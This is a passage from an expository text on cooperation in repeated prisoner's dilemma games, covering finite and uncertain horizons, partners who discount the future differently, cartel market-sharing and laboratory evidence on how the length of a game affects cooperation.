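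Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q, the probability Column assigns to Row playing tit for tat, but not on the length of the game. In the standing example, nobody defects while more than 6/q + 3 rounds remain, except possibly in equilibria that are worse for the players than some other equilibrium. That is 63 rounds if q is 10 percent and 603 if q is 1 percent, so a game of a thousand rounds has at least 937 rounds of cooperation when q is 10 percent. For a ten-round game, the formula does not guarantee any cooperation unless q is at least 86 percent. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so cooperation may well last longer.

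Cooperation can last until near the end even if Column knows that Row is ordinary, as long as this isn't common knowledge. If Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row will imitate tit for tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column will pretend to be fooled, because both do better that way. The same happens if Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure of that.

Whether doubt about a player's type can sustain cooperation depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose Column instead suspects that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, and so would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. If Column is known to be ordinary, both players still defect in every round. Column will defect in the last round, so even a Row who enjoys mutual cooperation will defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A tit-for-tat player is different because it cooperates in the last round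 if the other player cooperated in the round before, even though defecting would give it a higher payoff. If each player suspects the other of enjoying mutual cooperation, long cooperation becomes possible again, but so does constant defection.

This model is the best-known explanation of cooperation that lasts until shortly before a known end, and *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, reports that it appears to predict laboratory behaviour well. As a theory, it has the same problem as the folk theorem: Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the right small chance of irrationality can support any feasible and individually rational payoffs. They hoped that economists could at least judge an outcome by how plausible the irrationality behind it was. In their synthesis of this literature, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna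 (1998) proved that one type of irrational player can support all of the outcomes, which removes that test.

Abraham Neyman proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that cooperation is also possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Players may therefore cooperate even if each has a good idea of when the game will end. The backward induction argument against cooperation requires both players to recognise the same round as the last, and each to be sure that the other recognises it.

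### Small gains and small stakes at the end

In 1980 the economist Roy Radner suggested that players might ignore very small gains. Suppose two players plan to cooperate for 100 rounds, with grim trigger as the threat. The most either can gain is 2, by defecting in the last round, which averages 0.02 a round. If they ignore any gain of 0.05 a round or less, they will cooperate to the end, as they would in any game of at least 40 rounds.

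However, an average tolerance of 0.05 a round means ignoring a total gain of up to 50 in a game of a thousand rounds. Other economists have limited the total instead, but as Benoît and Krishna point out, a loss that is small compared with the whole game may be large compared with what remains of it. A player in the last round who turns down 5 to get 3 gives up two fifths of what is still available. Radner's idea is more convincing if players don't pay close attention to the end of the game, perhaps because keeping track takes effort. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, discusses models in which counting the rounds takes effort or players can count only so far.

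Players can also set money aside for the end. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which defecting in the last round gains a player 3. Before the game starts, both players pay into a joint account, which grows to 8 by the end. Each then proposes a way to divide it. If the proposals match, the money is divided that way, and if not, neither player gets anything. Any division is an equilibrium, so they can split the money equally if both have cooperated and give all 8 to the other player if one has defected. A defector would gain 3 but lose 4, so both cooperate in the last round. Defecting in the round before would then forfeit that cooperation, and by the same backward induction the players can cooperate in earlier rounds too. At 5 percent interest, each player needs to deposit only about 1.5 to have 4 after twenty years.

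Benoît and Krishna suggest that pensions and the gold watches some companies give retiring employees may deter defection in the last round. A guilty conscience can also deter it if the guilt outweighs the gain from defecting. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, model players who find defection less attractive the more they have cooperated. If defection has become unprofitable by the late rounds, the threat to stop cooperating can deter it from the first round on.

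### When another round becomes less and less likely

The games so far either have a last round or have the same chance of continuing after every round. Many relationships fit neither description. An ageing business partner, for example, may always have some chance of working another year, but that chance shrinks each year.

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the chance of another round falls towards zero without reaching it. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels in such a game, even though there is no fixed last round. Defecting on a cooperator always gains at least some fixed amount, and eventually the expected value of future rounds is too small to outweigh it. Every player defects from that point on and, by backward induction, in all earlier rounds too.

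The result can be different if the players can choose how much to cooperate, as firms do when they decide how much to produce. A firm that cuts its output slightly below the Cournot level gives up very little profit, while its rival gains much more. If a concession of 0.1 is worth about 0.1 to the rival, going back on it may gain the firm only about 0.01, because the gain from cheating near the Cournot level shrinks with the square of the concession. The firms can therefore keep cooperating by making smaller concessions as another round becomes less likely. Bernheim and Dasgupta found that this works only if the chance of another round falls slowly enough. Even a chance that halves every round meets their condition, but one that is squared every round (0.9, 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and so on) falls too fast.

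Another example from Benoît and Krishna shows that the line between finite and infinite games is crude. The chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls towards 0.5 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and cooperating against a defector pays −3. If defecting on a cooperator pays 4, the critical discount factor is 0.5. The chance of another round always stays above 0.5, so patient players can sustain cooperation. If defecting on a cooperator pays 5, the critical discount factor is 0.6. The chance of another round eventually falls below 0.6, and cooperation unravels from that point back to the first round, even if the point is very far away. If the chance starts at 0.995 and the gap between it and 0.5 shrinks by 1 percent a round, it takes 160 rounds to fall below 0.6.

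The difference between the two versions depends on how much the players can still lose at each point, compared with what they can gain by defecting. It can't come from whether the game is finite, because both versions go on for the same uncertain time. Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a number of ordinary rounds followed by an end-game. If the end-game has a good and a bad equilibrium for each player, and the gap between them is large enough, patient players can sustain cooperation in a long game. The gap doesn't have to grow with the number of rounds. The price war, the joint account and the possible tit-for-tat player all create such a gap.

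### Infinite games and mortal players

Economists have disagreed about whether an infinite game is a reasonable model of people, firms or governments, since none of them plays forever. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that a good model describes the situation as the players perceive it, which need not match its physical rules. On this view, an infinite game is the right model for people who treat a long relationship as open-ended, even if the relationship will certainly end.

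Benoît and Krishna report that Rubinstein extended the infinite model to games with a short, known length, and they find it hard to see why. They argue that an otherwise rational player would not mistake twenty rounds for infinitely many. The infinite model is consistent with people's cooperation in finite games, but it does not explain why they typically start defecting towards the end. Models in which players have doubts about their opponent, or settle for nearly the best payoff, fit that pattern better.

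Rubinstein's principle is sound, but it supports an infinite model only while the players aren't thinking about the end. Two firms with a ten-year contract may ignore its expiry in year two but be preoccupied with it in year nine, so neither a finite nor an infinite model would fit both years.

A short agreement can also have many rounds. If two firms have a one-year agreement and can respond to each other daily, defecting on the last day gains only 1/365 of what defecting on a cooperator for the full year would. With g = 1, that is less than 0.3 percent of a year's gain from cooperating. Benoît and Krishna prove that if players can respond often enough, any difference between the good and bad equilibria of an end-game, however small, is enough to sustain cooperation.

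Organisations also outlive the people who run them. Several economists have modelled groups in which members all retire at different times and new ones keep arriving. The group cannot threaten a departing member with later punishment, so it rewards members before they leave. In Benoît and Krishna's version, each member gets their favourite outcome for the last stretch before leaving, and any deviation ends cooperation for good. Younger members accept this because they expect their own turn later. Cooperation can then continue indefinitely even though every player has a known last round, provided younger members expect the group to last long enough to reward them too.

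## Partners who value the future differently

The conditions for cooperation so far assume that both players have the same discount factor, but real partners often value the future differently. Besides different interest rates, Obara and Zincenko (2017) point to managers in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*. Managers may have shorter horizons at one firm than at another, for instance because their pay depends on the current share price.

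In a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, cooperation lasts only if the less patient player values the future enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 from each player. If one has a δ of 0.8 and the other 0.3, the second will defect, so the first will too, and would do so even with a δ of 0.99. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies the extreme case, in which some players ignore the future and always choose what pays best in the current round. In a prisoner's dilemma, such players always defect, however patient the other side is.

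The patient side can do something about this if it can give the other a larger part of the gains.

### Sharing a market unequally

Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, studied firms with different discount factors that agree on a price and on how to divide the market. Suppose two firms sell an identical product at the same cost, and customers all buy from the cheaper one. Count the industry's profit at the agreed price as 1 a round. A firm with market share s earns s in every round, which is worth s/(1 − δ). If it slightly undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit of 1 once, and the price war that follows leaves both firms with nothing. It therefore keeps to the agreement if s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

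s ≥ 1 − δ

A firm with a δ of 0.8 needs at least 20 percent of the market, and a firm with a δ of 0.3 needs at least 70 percent. The two shares have to add up to 1, so the firms can collude only if (1 − δ₁) + (1 − δ₂) ≤ 1, which means that their discount factors must sum to at least 1. Here they sum to 1.1. The table shows what each firm's share is worth under different splits, compared with the 1 it would get by undercutting:

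| Impatient firm's share | Worth to impatient firm (δ = 0.3) | Worth to patient firm (δ = 0.8) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 2.50 | Impatient firm undercuts |
| 70% | 1.00 | 1.50 | Both stay, just |
| 75% | 1.07 | 1.25 | Both stay |
| 80% | 1.14 | 1.00 | Both stay, just |
| 85% | 1.21 | 0.75 | Patient firm undercuts |

An even split fails because the impatient firm would rather have the whole market once than half of it permanently. To keep its rival in the agreement, the patient firm has to reduce its own share from 50% to at most 30%, but it still does better than it would in a price war.

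The same reasoning works for any number of firms. A cartel of n firms can hold a price above cost only if their average discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n, the threshold each firm must meet when all are equally patient. According to Ortner (2026), in *Leader-Driven Collusion*, Harrington proved this for agreements in which firms' behaviour stays constant. Obara and Zincenko showed that it also holds when prices and shares can change over time. Uneven patience does not in itself make collusion harder, as long as the firms can divide the market as they like.

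Something similar holds outside price-fixing. In the standing example, where g is 1, suppose the patient player pays the impatient one after every round of mutual cooperation. With discount factors of 0.8 and 0.3, any payment between 0.4 and 0.6 of a player's gain from cooperation gives both players reason to cooperate. Only the average δ then has to reach g/(1 + g), not each player's own. Two governments are in this position if they can trade aid or market access for restraint on missiles. Otherwise, the less patient government's own δ must reach g/(1 + g).

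These results depend on several assumptions. The firms must be able to set their market shares freely. If customers instead split evenly between firms charging the same price, each firm needs a δ of at least 0.5. Firms must also detect undercutting within the round. If it stays hidden for two rounds, the required share rises to 1 − δ², and collusion fails because the two firms in the table would need 91 and 36 percent of the market. When each firm has limited capacity, Obara and Zincenko find that the average δ required rises with the price, so firms may be able to sustain a moderately high price but not the monopoly price.

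*Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) drops the assumption that each firm knows how patient the other is. In its model, impatient players can't cooperate, while two patient players could if each knew that the other was patient. Since neither knows, they have to find out from each other's moves, and whoever cooperates first risks the sucker's payoff.

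### Who gets the better deal

The impatient firm in the table could get anything from 70 to 80 percent. In Harrington's model, firms divide the market equally whenever both discount factors exceed 0.5. Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, found equal division surprising for firms with different discount factors, and modelled the negotiation as alternating offers. In this model, an impatient firm needs a larger share to keep to the agreement, but it is also more eager to settle, which weakens its bargaining position.

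With discount factors of 0.8 and 0.3, the split depends mainly on giving the impatient firm enough to keep it from cheating. Andersson's formulas give that firm 70 percent of the market if the patient firm makes the first offer and 76 percent if the impatient firm does. With 0.95 and 0.9, either firm would keep to the agreement for a tenth of the market, so bargaining alone determines the split, and the less patient firm gets 31 or 34 percent, depending on who makes the first offer. A firm's impatience therefore wins it concessions only if it might otherwise break the agreement.

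Ortner reports that the larger firms in several vitamin cartels gave up market share to smaller ones over time, to get them to join and keep them from cheating. He suggests that a large firm may be more patient because it can raise money more cheaply. The pattern fits the theory, but the smaller firms may have had other reasons to insist on a larger share.

### Trading payoffs over time

Players who discount the future differently can also gain by changing when each is paid. The impatient player takes more at the start and the patient one takes more later, as in a loan. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that such trades usually allow payoffs that no mixture of the one-round outcomes could give.

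Suppose that in the running example the patient player has a δ of 0.99 and the impatient one 0.9. Steady cooperation gives each an average of 3. Now suppose they agree that the impatient player will exploit the patient one for the first ten rounds, and the patient player will exploit the impatient one in every later round. The patient player then averages about 4.5 and the impatient one about 3.3, so both prefer this plan to steady cooperation.

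The plan fails in round eleven. The impatient player has already had its good years and would now get 0 in every round under the plan, but could get at least 1 by defecting. The patient player foresees this and never makes the loan. More patience on both sides does not help, because getting 0 forever is worse than getting 1 forever at any discount factor. Lehrer and Pauzner found that, however patient players are, they can't sustain many trades that would leave both better off overall than mutual defection, because each player must still find the deal worth keeping at every later point.

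A more modest plan does work. The impatient player still exploits the patient one for ten rounds, but after that they alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which the patient player exploits the impatient one. The patient player averages about 3.6 and the impatient one about 3.8. In the later phase the impatient player averages about 1.6, enough to keep it from defecting.

These trades need time, and Fujishige and Chen (2013) proved that the range of possible payoffs generally widens as the game gets longer. The trades also require both players to care a good deal about the future, since a player with a very low δ would never repay.

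The order in which partners profit can also reverse if one side designs the agreement. In Ortner's model, a patient cartel leader chooses the equilibrium that is best for itself. If six rivals each have a δ of 0.9 and the leader has a δ of 0.92, the leader serves the whole market for six rounds while the price climbs from about 53 percent of the monopoly level. Each rival then gets 10 percent of the market permanently. The rivals wait because they would lose that later share if they undercut the leader, and the low early price makes undercutting less tempting.

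Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested such trades in the laboratory. When the participants' discount factors differed a lot, the impatient one often took the higher payoff at first and the patient one took it from then on. Even small differences significantly reduced failures to coordinate, because the participants could agree to let the impatient one go first. But these were coordination games, in which the players mainly need to agree on who gets the better outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, the impatient player would have a stronger reason to defect once the patient player's turn came.

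### Organisations that outlast their members

A firm or government has no single discount factor, because its decision-makers change. If each of them cared only about their own years in the job, an organisation that expects to last a century might behave as if it had five years left. Benoît and Krishna's model shows one way to avoid this, through overlapping generations. The idea goes back to Cremer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986).

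Suppose a team has five members who each serve five years, with one retiring and one joining every year. Each year, a member can pay 1 to give all five members a benefit of 0.5 each. Because their careers are staggered, they can agree that everyone contributes except the member in their last year, and that if any of the other four fails to pay, nobody ever contributes again. If all five joined and left together, backward induction would rule out any contributions.

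Four people then contribute each year, so everyone receives 2. Contributors are left with 1, and the retiring member keeps the full 2. A member with one year left after this one gets 1 now and 2 next year by contributing, or 1.5 now and nothing next year by shirking. Members with longer left have more to lose, and the agreement holds for any δ above about a third. Cremer shows that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, which makes sense if they have the most future rewards at stake.

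Each year the team loses the cooperation of the member who is about to leave. That loss matters less if careers are long. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves that members can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. Unlike the theorems for games with a known last round or more than two players, this result needs no special condition on the one-round game.

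Cooperation in the team depends on a steady supply of successors. If the team knows it will close in year twenty, contributions unravel from that year back to the start. Newcomers must also learn what happened before they arrived. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studies organisations whose new members have no memory of earlier events. A newcomer who hasn't heard about a defection can't help punish it, and older members may prefer to keep quiet because the punishment would hurt them too.

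### Punishing a leader instead of a country

Colleagues can reward each other over a career, but a foreign government has little to offer a president who is about to retire. It can still choose which leaders to deal with. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) models two countries whose leaders play a prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the citizens can keep their leader or replace them at a cost K. If a leader defects on a cooperating partner, the other country never cooperates with that leader again, but it resumes cooperation as soon as a successor takes over.

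Let W be the value to a leader of one round in office, on the scale where the gain from mutual cooperation is 1. A leader who defects gains g at once. The citizens then remove the leader, who loses W in every later round but still benefits, like any other citizen, from the cooperation that the successor restores. The leader therefore cooperates if δW/(1 − δ) ≥ g, or

δ ≥ g/(g + W)

Under ordinary grim trigger, the threshold is g/(1 + g), so the threat works better whenever leaders value office more than the gain from cooperation. With g = 1 and W = 10, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/11.

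The citizens must be willing to replace the leader. They lose K now by doing so and gain 1 in every later round, so they do it only if K ≤ δ/(1 − δ). They will accept a loss of up to 9 at a δ of 0.9, but only 0.1 at a δ of 1/11. McGillivray and Smith use the same δ for leaders and citizens, so their most striking number, 1/11, requires K to be almost zero. The model is more persuasive when the leader is impatient and the citizens are patient. A leader with a δ of 0.3 fails the ordinary test in this example, but the threat of losing office is enough to secure cooperation, and citizens with a δ of 0.9 would readily carry it out.

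Other theories also hold that leaders suffer politically at home for breaking agreements, but McGillivray and Smith point out that most don't explain why citizens would punish a defection that benefited them. In their model, citizens may be glad the leader cheated but will still vote the leader out, because doing so restores cooperation. The model also avoids much of the renegotiation problem, since citizens can end the punishment themselves by replacing the leader.

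Both leaders must be easy to remove. If one is a secure autocrat, that leader fears only the country's loss, and the threshold goes back to g/(1 + g). Relations then stay bad until the autocrat leaves or dies. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan, whose Gulf neighbours cut economic ties after King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, they quickly offered help to his son, who had changed little. One case can't establish the theory, and the neighbours may also have offered help because they feared that Jordan would become unstable.

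The model also assumes that one identifiable person makes the decision, that everyone sees it, and that removed leaders never return. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith 2005) relaxes the second assumption by adding noise to the game. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Smith adds that citizens must know the punishment will end when the leader goes, because otherwise they have less reason to act.

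McGillivray and Smith's claim that punishing leaders never does worse than punishing countries is doubtful for a leader who has to leave office on a known date, as under a term limit. In the last round, the leader has no office left to lose and the successor won't be punished for what the leader did, so the leader loses nothing by defecting. A threat to punish the whole country could still restrain a leader who cares enough about what happens to it afterwards.

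## Laboratory experiments on the length of the game

Most direct tests of the theory come from laboratories, where an experimenter can set the payoffs and the chance of another round, and have hundreds of people play under the same conditions. Nobody can directly measure a government's discount factor or rerun a real rivalry with a different last round. The participants are usually university students who play anonymously at computers and earn cash in proportion to their points. They typically play many games of one or more rounds, with a new partner for each game.

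### Ending a game at random

An experiment has to end, but an open-ended game only requires that another round is always possible. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found a way to do this by using a random draw with known odds after every round to decide whether the same pair plays another. For example, if the pair stops whenever a four-sided die lands on one particular number, the continuation probability is 0.75.

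Because rounds follow each other within seconds, patience hardly matters and δ is almost exactly the continuation probability. Participants understand the odds fairly well. When Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, asked people how long such games last on average, their guesses averaged 1.96 rounds for a continuation probability of 0.5, where the correct answer is 2, and 3.81 rounds for 0.75, where it is 4.

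Axelrod's two tournaments used different stopping rules. In the first, 14 game theorists submitted programs for a game that they knew would last 200 rounds, so backward induction implied constant defection. In the second, each game among the 62 entries had a 0.99654 probability of continuing after each round, which gives an expected length of 289 rounds and an even chance of ending by round 200. Tit for tat won both tournaments. But the entrants were trying to win a tournament, and the games were very long in both, so the results are weak evidence on how people respond to the length of a game.

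### Why early experiments found so little

Roth and Murnighan compared continuation probabilities of 0.105, 0.5 and 0.895 and found first-round cooperation rates of 19, 30 and 36 percent, respectively. In their second study, in 1983, the rates were 18, 37 and 29 percent. In a public goods experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal (1994), people chose to contribute 29 percent of the time in one-shot play and 40 percent of the time when the continuation probability was 0.9. Roth concluded in 1995 that the results were equivocal.

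The two studies by Roth and Murnighan had design problems. The participants were really playing against the experimenter, who followed tit for tat or grim trigger without telling them. They also didn't earn money in proportion to their points. In the 1978 study, only the best player won a prize, so helping someone else score was a bad idea. Each participant played only one game under each condition, so nobody had much chance to learn.

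Dal Bó and Fréchette tested how much the lack of experience mattered. They pooled the original data from 15 later papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 different combinations of δ, g and ℓ. In all of these experiments people played at least seven games under the same conditions. From the pooled data they estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, for which g and ℓ are both 0.5:

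| First-round cooperation (%) | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's 1978 result | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| Estimate for a player's first game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Estimate for the seventh game | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Estimate for the fifteenth game | 20 | 50 | 81 |

In the first game, going from the lowest to the highest δ raises cooperation by 13 percentage points, close to the 17 points Roth and Murnighan found. By the fifteenth game, it raises cooperation by 61 points. People learn to defect in short games and to cooperate in long ones, so a study that stops after one game misses most of the effect.

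Some caution is warranted because Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote 40 percent of the papers, which supplied 73 percent of the participants, and because only 1,030 of all the participants reached a fifteenth game. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

People are about six percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous game lasted 15 rounds rather than five. This is surprising, because the chance of another round is fixed and the next partner is someone else. Perhaps people learn the value of cooperation from long games in a way they don't from being told that chance. People are also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their last partner did so in the first round, which makes more sense, because they learn something about the other people in the room.

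The theory requires players to respond to defection, so higher cooperation in longer games would not confirm it by itself. Players mostly do respond to defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared studies that inferred people's strategies from their choices or asked for them directly. Three simple strategies (always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat) made up the majority in 15 of 17 treatments, and unconditional cooperation was rare. When participants had to specify their strategies in a game with g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, about half chose always to defect at a δ of 0.5 or 0.75, but only 14 percent did at 0.9.

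Cooperation also depends on playing with the same partner each round. Dal Bó reports that John Duffy and Jack Ochs found 55 percent cooperation among fixed pairs with a continuation probability of 0.9, compared with 6 percent when participants changed partners after every round.

### Testing the two thresholds

Dal Bó and Fréchette also sorted their data by two thresholds for δ. Cooperation can be an equilibrium above g/(1 + g). The stricter threshold, (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), also allows for doubt about whether the other player will cooperate.

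| First-round cooperation (%) | Cooperation not an equilibrium | Cooperation an equilibrium | Stricter threshold not met | Stricter threshold met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| Seventh game | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| Fifteenth game | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Both thresholds separate games with little cooperation from games with a good deal of it, and they do so more accurately once players have some experience. But about half of experienced players still defect in the first round when cooperation is an equilibrium, and more than a third defect when the stricter threshold is met. When cooperation is an equilibrium but the stricter threshold is not met, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games.

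The averages hide large differences between games. These are five of the treatments, with the confidence in the other player that each requires for cooperation to pay:

| g | ℓ | δ | Equilibrium threshold | Stricter threshold | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, seventh game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 80% | 5% or less |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 35% | about a third |
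| 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 22% | 30% |
| 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 5% | 86% |

The top two rows come from groups of only 20 people each, but the same pattern appears in the pooled data. Cooperation becomes common only when δ is well above the stricter threshold, where a player needs very little trust in the other to try it. In the game with g = 1 and ℓ = 8, almost nobody tried cooperating, although cooperation was an equilibrium.

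### When one side gains less

Nearly all of these experiments gave both players the same payoffs. Firms in a cartel and countries in a treaty usually gain different amounts, and Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, tested whether unequal gains make cooperation harder. Their 770 students played one of three versions of the game at a δ of 0.1 or 0.8. Mutual cooperation paid 9 each in the first version, 6 each in the second, and 9 to one player and 6 to the other in the third. In all three versions, mutual defection paid 3 each, and a player who defected on a cooperator got 10 while the cooperator got nothing.

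| First-round cooperation (%) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain a lot (9 and 9) | 40 | 70 |
| Both gain less (6 and 6) | 11 | 34 |
| Unequal gains (9 and 6) | 12 | 32 |

People cooperated about as much when their gains were unequal as when both gained the smaller amount. Bland and colleagues conclude that the inequality itself didn't deter cooperation. The player who gets 6 needs a δ of at least 0.57 to cooperate, while the one who gets 9 needs only 0.14, so the weaker incentive determined how much people cooperated. This parallels the rule that the less patient partner determines whether an agreement with fixed payoffs lasts.

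At a δ of 0.8, cooperation rose to 50 percent when players with unequal payoffs swapped roles every round. Over a long game, swapping gives both players an average of about 7.5 from mutual cooperation, which strengthens the weaker player's incentive to cooperate. Two governments could similarly take turns receiving the larger benefit, provided that each trusts the other to honour the arrangement.

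One exception was the game with the highest payoffs, where 40 percent cooperated even at a δ of 0.1, although the theory predicts that people who care only about money will all defect. Defecting against a cooperator paid only 1 point more than mutual cooperation, and some people evidently weren't willing to take that extra point at someone else's expense.

### Known and random endings compared

People cooperate more in longer games, but this might be because they expect more rounds, even if they know which is the last, rather than because of the shadow of the future. To separate the two explanations, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a known last round.

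Pedro Dal Bó ran a prisoner's dilemma experiment with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2001 and 2002. In half of the sessions, one student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the game would continue, with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other half, everyone knew that games would last exactly one, two or four rounds. No two people met in more than one game, and nobody's choices could affect the people they would meet later. Participants earned about $19 each for a session of roughly an hour.

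The table shows the percentage who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three games of each treatment, in which people were still learning:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, four rounds expected | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Known ending, exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Random ending, two rounds expected | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Known ending, exactly two rounds | 13 | 7 | – | – |

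About 10 percent of people cooperated both in one-shot games and in the last round of games known to last four rounds, so people treated a known last round much like a single meeting. They also anticipated the ending and cooperated less from the first round on. In that round, 35 percent cooperated in the four-round games, compared with 46 percent in games without a known last round. The gap is too large to be chance but modest, so much of the early cooperation in the four-round games occurred despite the known ending.

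The gap in cooperation widened as subjects gained experience. Between the first game and the tenth, cooperation over all rounds fell from 32 to 21 percent in games known to last four rounds. In games with a δ of 0.75, it rose from 40 to 46 percent, with large swings in between.

Dal Bó also used two similar payoff tables. In the first, g was 1.17 and the critical discount factor was 0.54. In the second, g was 0.83 and the critical discount factor was 0.45. At a δ of 0.5, therefore, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium only with the second table. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first table and in 19 percent with the second. The stricter threshold can't explain this difference, because the tables have the same g + ℓ and so the same threshold of 0.67. It does help explain why even 19 percent is low, since δ was below that threshold.

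Cooperation also depended on what participants had just played. At a δ of 0.5, 38 percent cooperated after playing the longer games, but only 15 percent did after playing one-shot games. The payoffs and the odds of another round were identical, so participants' recent experience must have changed what they expected of one another. Whether two firms or governments cooperate might likewise depend on their past experience as well as their incentives.

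Unlike Dal Bó, Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues found no more cooperation with random endings than with known ones in a public goods experiment, though contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when the ending was known. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants what they expected the other player to do. The participants' predictions were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with known and random endings. Someone who begins to defect near a known end is therefore usually acting on an accurate prediction of what the other player will do.

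### Slow unravelling

According to backward induction, people should defect throughout a game with a known ending, or learn to do so with experience. Early experiments gave conflicting results. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had people play many ten-round games and found that the point after which both players defected came earlier as they gained experience. James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) found that the first defection came later with experience.

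Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and found that the same learning process could both delay defection and bring it forward. Beginners play erratically, defecting early and then going back to cooperation. With practice, they adopt what the paper calls a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round as long as the other player does, and defect from then on. This makes accidental early defections rarer, so the average first defection comes later. But once people use threshold strategies, the chosen round gradually moves earlier, because each player does best to defect one round before the other.

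Which effect is easier to see depends on the payoffs, the number of rounds in the game, and how long the experiment runs. In the earlier experiments, average cooperation rose as players gained experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight.

Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment at New York University, in which students played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. In the eight-round games with milder payoffs, last-round cooperation fell towards zero. Cooperation in the seventh round rose briefly and then fell, and in the sixth it rose for longer before falling. First-round cooperation climbed to almost 90 percent and was still at that level in the thirtieth game. Cooperation was therefore unravelling from the last round backwards, but the unravelling hadn't come close to the first round. In simulations with a learning model fitted to the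 players' choices, cooperation kept falling slowly but could remain substantial for a very long time when the payoffs favoured it.

They also tested a common explanation for why people cooperate more in longer games, which is that backward induction gets harder with more steps. A longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, while the loss from trying it on a defector stays the same. Suppose a player chooses between grim trigger and constant defection in a game of H rounds. Grim trigger brings H against another grim trigger and −ℓ against a defector, and constant defection brings 1 + g and 0. Grim trigger is the better choice if the probability that the other player uses it is at least

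ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

In the standing example, that is 14 percent for four rounds and 5 percent for ten. (A player could do better still by defecting in the last round, so this is only a measure of how attractive cooperation is at the start.)

Embrey and colleagues chose their payoffs so that this probability was about 42 percent both in a four-round game with mild payoffs and in an eight-round game with harsher ones. If the number of rounds mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game, but first-round cooperation was mostly between 40 and 60 percent in both games, with no significant difference. People seem to cooperate more in longer games because they have more to gain, not because they can't think through all the rounds to the end.

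Thirty games may still be too few to show where unravelling leads. Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) ran an online experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection moved to earlier rounds for about a week and then stopped moving. About 40 percent of the players kept cooperating until the other side defected, even though it cost them money, and Mao and colleagues argue that a minority of this size can keep cooperation going among everyone else. This is close to the assumption in reputation models that players suspect some others of reciprocating, except that here some players really did.

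Known endings can also produce more cooperation than random ones if players can react immediately. Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2015) let pairs switch between cooperating and defecting almost continuously, and found that cooperation was easier to achieve and sustain with a known ending. People still defected near the end, but they learned to do so later. This agrees with the theoretical result that a known last round has little effect on cooperation if players can respond often enough. It also limits what one can infer from Dal Bó's result, because the last round made up a quarter of his four-round games.

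### When the other player's strategy is known

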